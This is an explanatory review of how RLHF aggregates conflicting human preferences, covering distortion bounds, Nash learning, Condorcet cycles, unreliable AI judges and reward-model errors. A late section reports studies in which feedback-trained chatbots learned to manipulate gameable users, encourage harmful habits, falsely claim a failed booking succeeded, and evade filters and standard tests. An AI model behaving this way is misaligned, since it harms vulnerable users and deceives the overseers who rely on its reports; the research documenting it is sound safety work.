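Some loss is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6 and 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair of answers splits about 50/50. No method can then identify the special answer, although its average value is about 2.3 times that of any other.

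Nash learning from human feedback does as well as any method can in the worst case. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of the comparisons against any other policy's answers, and it does this without using scores. The policy may mix several answers, for example when a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare Nash learning's worst case with the upper bound for RLHF when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

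| Chance of picking the best possible answer over the worst | β | Nash learning | RLHF, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

RLHF's exact worst case lies somewhere between the last two columns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

When the policy also has to stay close to a reference model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c, in which nearly all comparisons involve c. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of a and b wrong. The reference model almost never gives answer c, so the policy can't move far toward it and instead picks the worse of a and b. If developers choose which pairs to compare in certain correlated ways,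 RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

This case depends on comparing answers that the model would rarely give. The usual practice of comparing a recent model's own answers should reduce the mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is without a mismatch.

Nash learning's guarantee is also limited, because it applies to the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. A policy could satisfy the guarantee while giving low-income students nothing they need.

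### Worst cases and ordinary data

A distortion of 5.5 describes a population chosen to make the method fail as badly as possible, so it does not predict that a chatbot will deliver 18% of its possible value. The college example shows how extreme such a population may have to be. If we divide all its values by 10 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, the reward model gets the order wrong only when β is above about 51. At β = 4.6, the aid information wins 59% of comparisons. But the Bradley-Terry formula may understate the problem, because a wealthy student might skip information about grants every time, even if it barely bothers her.

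Aouad and colleagues provide some evidence about less extreme populations. They used a language model to simulate 200 people, based on each person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and to estimate their preferences for 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A standard reward model ranked 12% to 13% of the pairs differently than the simulated population's mean values did. Their own method, which minimizes the number of wrongly predicted choices instead of log loss, ranked 8% differently. This method recovers the ranking by mean value if people's opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean. The simulated opinions did not meet that condition, but the method still did better than the standard model.

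Two simulated people typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring an answer. Real people may differ more, since one language model played all 200 people, and the gap between the methods grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences. But a count of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't measure the value lost, and many of the errors could involve answers of almost equal value.

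### Policies trained on conflicting labels

Few experiments vary the share of conflicting labels and then test the trained policy. Páez Franco's bachelor's thesis, *The Human Factor* (2024), did this in three simulated control tasks. A program compared short stretches of behavior by their true reward, and Páez Franco randomly reversed 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its preferences.

In the simplest task, swinging up a pendulum, reversing 25% of the preferences made no significant difference if the learner asked about the comparisons it was least certain of. At 40%, performance dropped sharply. In the other two tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk, even 25% did significant harm. In the landing task, asking about uncertain comparisons gave the best result without conflict, an average reward of −989, but the worst with heavy conflict, about −30,000. With randomly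 chosen comparisons, the average was −2,210 without conflict and about −18,000 with heavy conflict.

With unlimited data, reversing 25% of the comparisons at random would not change the order of the scores. The damage therefore probably came from having too few comparisons, since Páez Franco had to limit their number. The exact thresholds are also uncertain because each condition had only three training runs.

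Studies of generative models found the same trend. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), language models trained with DPO quickly got worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones as the share of reversed labels grew, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better. In *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), an image model trained with a version of DPO eventually failed completely. The researchers used reversed labels as a stand-in for minority tastes but acknowledged that real minority preferences aren't random.

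Random reversals weaken every preference, whereas a minority with stable tastes pulls the learner in a consistent direction. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses a more suitable design, with 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. One group usually prefers concise answers, another detailed ones, and the third formal, technical ones.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) separated majority from minority preferences when testing models trained with DPO. During training, the models increasingly favored the answers that the majority preferred. On minority preferences, they favored the wrong answer from the start, and did so more strongly as training continued. Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts this magnification.

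Knowing which raters belong to the minority does not fully solve the problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested a method that trains a reward model for each group and then maximizes the score of the worse-off group. In its film-review task, most raters preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The method came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority made up about 20% of the raters, because a smaller minority supplied too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model.

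### Whether a shared system should compromise

People who share one system may have good reason to want a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favors answers with broad support over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. The medium-length answer is an example of one with broad support. Ranking answers by mean value could instead give a few people with extreme preferences control over the system, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The classic objection to Borda count is that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate will lose to one that nobody minds.

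But the option with the highest Borda count isn't always a compromise. Suppose the college chatbot could also mention the aid program in one line, which is worth 0.98 to high-income students and 9 to low-income ones, and so would serve nearly everyone well. If users reliably choose what they value more, the one-line mention beats the full aid information 80% of the time and the other content 20% of the time, for a Borda count of 50%. The other content still wins, with a Borda count of 80%. The medium-length answer won because it was the minority's first choice and the majority's second, whereas the one-line mention is everyone's second choice.

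Making people choose only one answer can also hide a compromise they would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 321 cases in which people judged several answers, and in most cases more than one answer was acceptable. Keeping only the majority's favorite sometimes discarded another answer that most people had supported.

Halpern and colleagues give an example in which comparisons don't show which answer is the compromise. One answer is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The means are equal and each answer wins half of the comparisons, so a reward model gives them the same score, even if everyone would accept the first as fairer. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, provided the developer records that the same person made both.

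## Majority preferences that run in a circle

In the example with answers of three lengths, a majority of users preferred the long answer to each of the others. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. Sometimes no option wins in this way, even when each person's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
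|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (short answer) | B (medium) | C (long) |
| 2 | B (medium) | C (long) | A (short) |
| 3 | C (long) | A (short) | B (medium) |

The third group wants every detail or, failing that, just the bottom line. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Hiring more careful raters would not remove it, because no rater has made a mistake.

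The third group's unusual taste completes the cycle. If each user had an ideal length and liked answers less the further their length was from it, majority preferences could not form a cycle. Cycles are more likely when answers differ in several qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length, and people weigh those qualities differently.

### How data collection picks the winner

A reward model that gives each answer a single score must either rank the three answers in order or score them equally. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this cycle to show that the result depends on which pairs the developers happen to compare.

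| Comparisons in the dataset | Ranking by fitted score |
|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | A, B and C tie |
| No A–C comparisons | A, then B, then C |
| No A–B comparisons | B, then C, then A |
| No B–C comparisons | C, then A, then B |

When all pairs are equally common, every answer wins half of its comparisons. If the A–C comparisons are missing, the data look like ordinary agreement. The fitted scores put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, which matches the collected choices exactly. But they imply that A would beat C 80% of the time, when it would actually win 33%. A developer who tested the reward model only on more A–B and B–C comparisons would not find this error.

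A milder imbalance can also determine which answer the policy favors. If the dataset has half as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair, A scores only 0.17 above B and 0.34 above C. But with a penalty weight τ of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, reinforcement learning would magnify this small lead until the policy gave A about 82% of the time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. In a cycle, some answer must have the highest score, yet a majority prefers another answer to it. Without a cycle, the answers can always be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, and given descending scores. Training may still not find those scores,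 as happened in the earlier example with three lengths.

The same paper proves that if people's rankings are random in a particular way, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. With three people, three answers and every ranking equally likely, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18, but a language model can answer a prompt in a vast number of ways. This does not mean that cycles matter for almost every prompt, because real rankings are far from random and a cycle might involve only bad answers that the policy never gives. A related result is more relevant because it concerns the top of the ranking. Under the same assumptions, the chance that some answer beats all others also shrinks toward zero. With three raters, having a hundred times as many answers makes that chance about ten times smaller.

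### Retraining in circles

Suppose developers retrain the chatbot each month to beat the previous version. If the first version gives A, the second gives C, the third gives B, and the fourth gives A again. Users prefer each version to its predecessor by two to one, so the developers see steady progress even though the chatbot returns to A every three months.

Real training methods take smaller steps. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when such a loop settles. They studied identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of direct preference optimization that maximizes the policy's chance of being preferred, minus the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. Their model of repeated training has two settings. One, α, is how closely the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that the developers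 replace every round. The other, λ, is the share of comparison answers that come from the latest policy instead of a fixed source. If each majority in the cycle is 50% plus a, the policy keeps oscillating when

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

In the two-to-one cycle, a is 1/6. The next table applies the paper's formulas to this case, with all comparison answers coming from the latest policy.

| Reference model | Oscillates if τ is below | Certain to settle if τ is above |
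|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Mostly the latest policy (α = 0.9) | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Always the latest policy (α = 1) | any value | never |

These values of τ aren't directly comparable with those in ordinary RLHF, because IPO maximizes a probability rather than a score. The last row is the most useful. A penalty for departing from the previous version makes each step smaller, but the policy still circles because nothing pulls it back toward the middle, as a fixed reference would. Drawing half of the comparison answers from a fixed source also helps, and would halve all the thresholds in the table.

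The researchers tested this in simulations on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers, they picked one quality at random to decide which was better, which produced 118 sets of four answers with cyclic preferences. Oscillation grew on average as the reference followed the policy more closely or as τ fell, though some sets needed more extreme settings than others. On 4,924 sets with a clear order, the policy almost always gave the top answer under the same settings. The simulations updated a table of four probabilities, so they are evidence about the mathematics of the loop but don't measure how often language models go through it.

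### A mixture that no rival beats

A policy that goes from A to C to B spends a third of its time on each. If developers kept all three versions and picked one at random for each question, no rival could beat this mix on average. Answer C, for instance, would win two-thirds of the time against A, one-third against B and half against itself, for an average of 50%.

Nash learning is meant to find this kind of mixture. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the method as a game between two policies, each trained to give the answer that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing only its own answers. This equilibrium doesn't depend on which pairs of answers the developers sampled, provided they can estimate the preference between any two.

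The mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users. The chatbot should then give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, according to the formula in Pásztor and colleagues' paper. Each answer's share equals the margin between the other two. For example, B beats C by 75% to 25%, a margin of 50 points, so A gets 50%. Users see B least, although it is the favorite of the second-largest group.

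Pásztor and colleagues point out that randomizing also has a drawback, because people who ask the same question twice may get different answers. This hardly matters for a poem, but a parent who asks whether a feverish baby needs emergency care should not get an answer that depends on chance.

Liu, Long and colleagues see the randomness as a benefit, because the chatbot still sometimes gives answers that minorities prefer. They proved that, without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The protection for minorities is therefore accidental, since a chatbot trained this way always gives A if 51% of users prefer A to everything else, however much the other 49% dislike it.

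The mixture also doesn't make people happier on average in the example with three equal groups. If the chatbot always gave A, a third of users would get their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. With the mixture, each user gets their first, second and last choice a third of the time each. This spreads the disappointment more fairly and gives developers a stable target.

### Settling in the last round

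Many methods are proven to reach the Nash mixture only when their policies are averaged over all rounds, and the latest policy may keep circling. Using the average would require storing and running every past model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls prohibitive for large language models. Developers therefore need a method whose last policy is close to the Nash mixture.

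Simple updates fail in the three-way cycle because each one moves the policy farther from the even mixture. If the even mixture is the center of a circle and the current policy is a point on the circle, an update moves the policy along the tangent, which always takes it outside the circle. A step half as long as the radius increases the distance from the center by about 12%.

EGPO avoids this by taking a trial step, calculating the update that the preferences would produce from there, and applying that update at the original point. This update points partly inward, so with the same step size, the policy ends up 10% closer to the center instead of 12% farther away.

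Other methods continually pull the policy toward a reference policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm in the original Nash learning paper, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. Its last policy converges, but the reference shifts the solution it reaches. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that another look-ahead method, optimistic multiplicative weights, converges without this pull.

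| Method | What converges | Solution it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | Average over rounds | Nash mixture |
| Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) | Average over rounds | Nash mixture |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Mixture shifted toward the reference |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | Last policy | Nash mixture |
| EGPO | Last policy | Shifted mixture, or close to the Nash mixture with a small penalty |
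| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last policy | Nash mixture, under a strict condition |

The strict condition requires some Nash mixture to give every possible answer a positive probability. It fails if one possible answer loses to all the others, as a nonsensical answer surely would. On a three-way cycle, where the condition holds, the method still oscillated before it settled.

Most of these proofs also assume that the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, whereas a language model's answers all depend on the same parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-round convergence in a more realistic setting. Because its analysis of plain self-play pointed to a possible stability problem, the paper adds a stabilizing step.

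### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomization by having two policies take turns. The leader answers first, and the follower sees that answer and tries to give one that people would prefer. The leader learns to choose the answer that does best against the follower's reply. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the leader always gives A, because 40% of users prefer A to its strongest rival, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B.

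This is useful if a dissatisfied user can ask for another answer. The table gives the chance that a user in the example with equal groups has seen their favorite answer.

| Answers seen | Nash mixture | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

The follower goes around the cycle, so it never repeats an answer before the user has seen all three. A Nash policy that avoided repeating itself would do equally well here, so the advantage doesn't depend on the leader's strategy.

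The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately with their method, with Nash-MD and with ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward. They used five reward models instead of human judges, each trained on one quality in the HelpSteer2 data, such as correctness or brevity. Each cell in the next table shows the average share of the five votes that the row model won against the column model.

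| Model | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59% | – | 39% | 39% |
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – | 50% |
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% | – |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% | 61% |

The follower has the advantage of seeing a first attempt, but the chance to revise doesn't by itself explain its success. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the judges preferred the revision only 49% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RLHF had collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics, so the comparison with it is not very informative about cycles.

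The advantage did not hold for larger models. With 1.5 billion parameters, the follower won 51% against Nash-MD, and with 3 billion it won 49%. The leader won only 38% and 36%, although the researchers think longer training might have helped it at the larger size. In a separate run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won more comparisons than the leader on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model judges the answers, but it followed precise instructions correctly 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the leader. The method's proof of convergence covers only the average over rounds.

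### How common cycles are among people

Cycles are rare in elections. *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, by Barbaro and Kurella, found a cyclical majority in just one of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner.

Condorcet winners are less common in less formal votes. Only 74% of the 22,309 online polls in the same paper had one, though some of the rest may be ties, since these polls tend to be small. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. In 86% of its contests there was an outright winner, and in another 8% an option tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, so following the losses from one option to the next must eventually lead around a circle.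 Among rankings of cities, the share of such contests was 35%. The 6% isn't an estimate for human opinion, because the collection also treats sports results such as the Tour de France as elections.

Majority preferences could be more prone to cycles over chatbot answers than over politicians, because there are more answers to choose from and many are close in quality. To test this, enough people would have to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. A dataset with only two answers per prompt can't reveal a cycle.

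Public votes on Chatbot Arena offer indirect evidence, though about whole models rather than single answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes comparing versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. People's choices can therefore depart systematically from the formula and still fit nearly the same ranking.

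Some widely quoted cycles come from the way researchers built their data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* reports cycles for 57% of prompts, but its five "annotators" were reward models for different qualities. The researchers also compared 20 answers per prompt, which form 1,140 groups of three, and a single odd judgment can create a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made its cyclic test data by switching the criterion from one pair of answers to the next.

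### Cycles in AI judges

A single AI judge can have cyclic preferences, even without any disagreement between people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on sets of three answers to the same instruction, each from a different model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four other judges.

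| Judge | Share of cyclic cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Four other models | 0.8–4.1% | *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* |

A judge that decided every pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of cases, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance by this measure. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three models were similarly good. Current models are well ahead of all these judges and may be more consistent.

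A low average rate of cycles can hide a few documents where cycles are common. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found at least one cycle in a third to a half of the documents, depending on the judge, and 30% of the triples in the worst document were cyclic. A policy trained on such a judge's preferences could have a stable target for most prompts but not for a few.

Some of these cycles are errors. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, and Xu and colleagues found that showing each pair in both orders reduced the problem. *TrustJudge* (2025) used a different way of obtaining verdicts and reduced violations by 11 to 37 percentage points in sets of five answers. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment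 Distribution* (2025), asking judges to reason before comparing two answers made their verdicts more accurate but also more cyclic, which suggests that incompetence is not the only cause of cycles.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a data-cleaning method that treats cycles in AI feedback as unreliable judgments and filters them out, but warns that the method may discard valid preferences when a cycle is genuine.

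### Cycles among trained models

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters by six methods and used another trained model to judge the results. Nash-MD's two best versions won about 73% of comparisons against the reference model, and MPO's won 70% to 72%. But MPO's versions won 51% to 54% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD's. These results don't form a cycle, because the reference model lost to both, though the researchers call them non-transitive. All their results fit a single ranking, with EGPO at the top. The models Pásztor and colleagues trained also form no cycle at any of the three sizes they compared.

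Xu and colleagues looked for cycles among 20 existing chatbots and found none when the judge saw every pair in both orders. They found a few when the judge saw each pair only once, in random order. The cycles on individual instructions were apparently too scattered to produce a cycle among whole models.

These comparisons involve finished models or a few selected versions, so they would not detect a single policy cycling during training. To detect that, developers would have to compare each new version with versions from several rounds earlier, not just its predecessor, because every version in a cycle beats the one before. They would also have to compare versions prompt by prompt, because a policy could cycle on a few divisive questions while improving on the rest.

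## How optimization exploits supervisors' errors and differences

Random errors mostly cancel when a learner averages many labels, but they bias the result upward when it searches for the highest rating. Suppose a chatbot writes ten equally good answers to the question about the feverish baby, and a physician rates each answer once, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The answers are equally good, so the highest rating is the one with the largest upward error, and on average it overstates its answer's quality by about 1.5. With a hundred answers, the overstatement is about 2.5. Smith and Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

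If four physicians rate every answer and the developer takes the mean, the noise halves, and so does the overstatement. This requires the physicians to err independently. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The table applies it to the example.

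| Physicians per answer | Correlation between their errors | Overstatement, best of 10 | Overstatement, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.78 |

If physicians' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from four physicians to a hundred hardly helps, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Shared errors can change which answer is chosen only if they differ between answers. If every physician overrates all ten answers by the same amount, the ratings are too high but the same answer still ranks first.

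### What the noise costs

When the answers are equally good, a developer who picks the one with the highest rating only overestimates its quality. If answer quality and rating noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of ten answers appears to be 2.2 better than average but is really 1.1 better. Perfect ratings would have found one that was 1.5 better. With three times as much noise, the top-rated answer appears to be 4.9 better than average but is really 0.5 better. Selection still helps in both cases, but by less than the ratings suggest.

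Choosing changes by noisy measurements can do harm when most of the options are worse than what the developer already has. Suppose every proposed change to a chatbot lowers its quality by 1, and the measured effect has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the changes will look like improvements, and their measured gains will average about 0.5. A developer who adopts them will see progress at every step while the chatbot gets worse.

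*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this kind of selection in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. The final score overstated accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

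The noise here came from having few questions, not from human raters, but the arithmetic is the same for both. The overstatement did not always mean a worse result. Larger test sets led to larger real gains on one task but not on another, and the outright decline that Hu and Tang saw in some exploratory runs did not recur in their preregistered ones. One possible reason is that the program reused the same questions in every round. A version that won partly by luck leaves a high score for later versions to beat, so the program may reject most later changes, good or bad.

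### Errors that a policy can find again

A physician who misreads an answer may well read it correctly the next time, but a reward model that has learned her mistake repeats it whenever it scores that answer. A policy can then collect the undeserved score repeatedly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models tend to memorize wrong labels and how reinforcement learning then amplifies the errors.

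Training several reward models and averaging their scores removes some of these errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), 25% of the training labels were noise, yet policies trained on an ensemble stayed close to their best performance over 10,000 training steps. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also found ensembles more robust than single reward models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately. But policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. Members that learn from the same labels are likely to share the systematic errors in those labels.

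Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives two extra points to answers that contain a stock phrase about seeing a doctor. The scores are exactly what they would be if the phrase really made an answer two points better. Developers need an outside check, as they do with panels of similar teachers, but noise in that check looks just like a shared error.

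### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

Reward models also make errors that may not come from any supervisor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether a reward model would reverse its preference between two answers when they were reworded without changing their meaning. A program found the words in each answer that most affected the gap between their scores, and a language model replaced them with near-synonyms. The program repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the preference flipped. A second test kept the original wording but added a sentence of warning to the better answer and a sentence of praise to the worse one.

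The table gives the share of preferences that flipped on Anthropic's harmlessness data, counting only pairs that the reward model had originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Reworded answers | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for flips, so an ordinary paraphrase would cause far fewer. They are still relevant to training, because reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score. The second test is a less convincing test of meaning, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning about itself. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a similar weakness in robotics, where a reward model may score the same robot motion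 as a success or a failure depending on how the goal is phrased.

The researchers attribute the problem to features of the text that predict people's preferences in the training data but stop predicting them when the wording changes. They did not test whether inconsistent supervisors contribute. This is plausible, because Wu found that reversed labels shrink the gaps between scores, and a smaller gap should be easier to reverse. But a reward model could also learn such features from perfectly consistent labels. To test whether inconsistency contributes, researchers could train otherwise identical reward models on more and less consistent labels and run the same search on each.

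### Policies that can tell their judges apart

A policy has to compromise between supervisors only if it can't tell who will judge it. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice, and the other two approve only when the chatbot encourages whatever they already want to do. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, sound advice gets 98% approval and encouragement gets 2%. If it can, it gets 100% by giving each group what it approves of. The second group's small size does little to prevent this, because encouraging those two users doesn't reduce approval from the rest.

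Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on a chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback over several rounds. The conversations included therapy-like talks, requests for advice, political questions and attempts to book a ticket.

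At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behavior could win the user's approval. The chatbot learned such behavior within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, for example, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had worked.

The researchers then mixed gameable users with others in the therapy-like conversations. The chatbot received background notes implying that a user was either easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the notes gave other cues instead of describing anyone as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users looked no different from the original.

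Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

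This study shows that the mechanism works, but not how common it is. The researchers wrote the rules for what each kind of user would approve, and real vulnerable users may be harder to recognize. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves, since their messages reveal something about them.

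### When larger models exploit users more

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmful its behavior was toward gameable users than toward the others. The last column of the table shows how this gap correlated with model size.

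| Setting | Chatbot's role | Sign that a user was gameable | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talks | Therapist | Description in the chatbot's instructions | −0.84 |
| Advice | General assistant | Writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users made little reliable difference. But when the researchers also made both groups' messages similar in style, larger models again exploited users less. Larger models may respond more cautiously to a clear warning sign but also be better at noticing, and using,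 a subtle sign that someone wants validation.

In the therapy setting, safety training protected against exploitation, rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to each prompt, so a model could learn only from answers it was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst examples from a batch of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful answer more chance of entering the training data.

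A developer can't rely on a quick check before training. Some models began with no gap and later diverged sharply, including one that behaved well for half the training run and then became worse than smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to frontier models, which are much larger than any they tested. Their simulated users are also a weakness, because a second language model often disagreed with the one that supplied the approval ratings.

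### Supervisors who misreport their preferences

Supervisors who want to influence a shared model may do better by misreporting their views. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this follows from their result on Borda count, a voting rule long known to reward misreporting.

In the earlier example with three answer lengths, 55% of users prefer long to medium to short, and 45% prefer medium to short to long. The table gives each answer's Borda count when users report honestly and when they don't.

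| What users report | Long | Medium | Short | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% | Medium |
| The majority puts medium last | 55% | 45% | 50% | Long |
| The minority also puts short first | 55% | 22.5% | 72.5% | Short |

The majority gets its favorite by pretending to dislike the medium answer. The minority prefers short to long, so it can retaliate by pretending to like the short answer best. The chatbot then gives short answers, although every user would rather have a medium one. A reward model trained on these reports would fit them as usual, with no sign that anything was wrong.

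Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, which implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the theorem to work out how much value can be lost when a training method makes honesty always the best strategy. Such a method must either follow one fixed supervisor or choose between two fixed options. Everyone else may hate that supervisor's favorite, and both fixed options may be worthless. With k supervisors, the method can therefore achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value, or 10% with ten supervisors.

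Ignoring the problem can be even worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that for one existing method, a single strategic supervisor can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating how much she cares about something that hardly matters to anyone.

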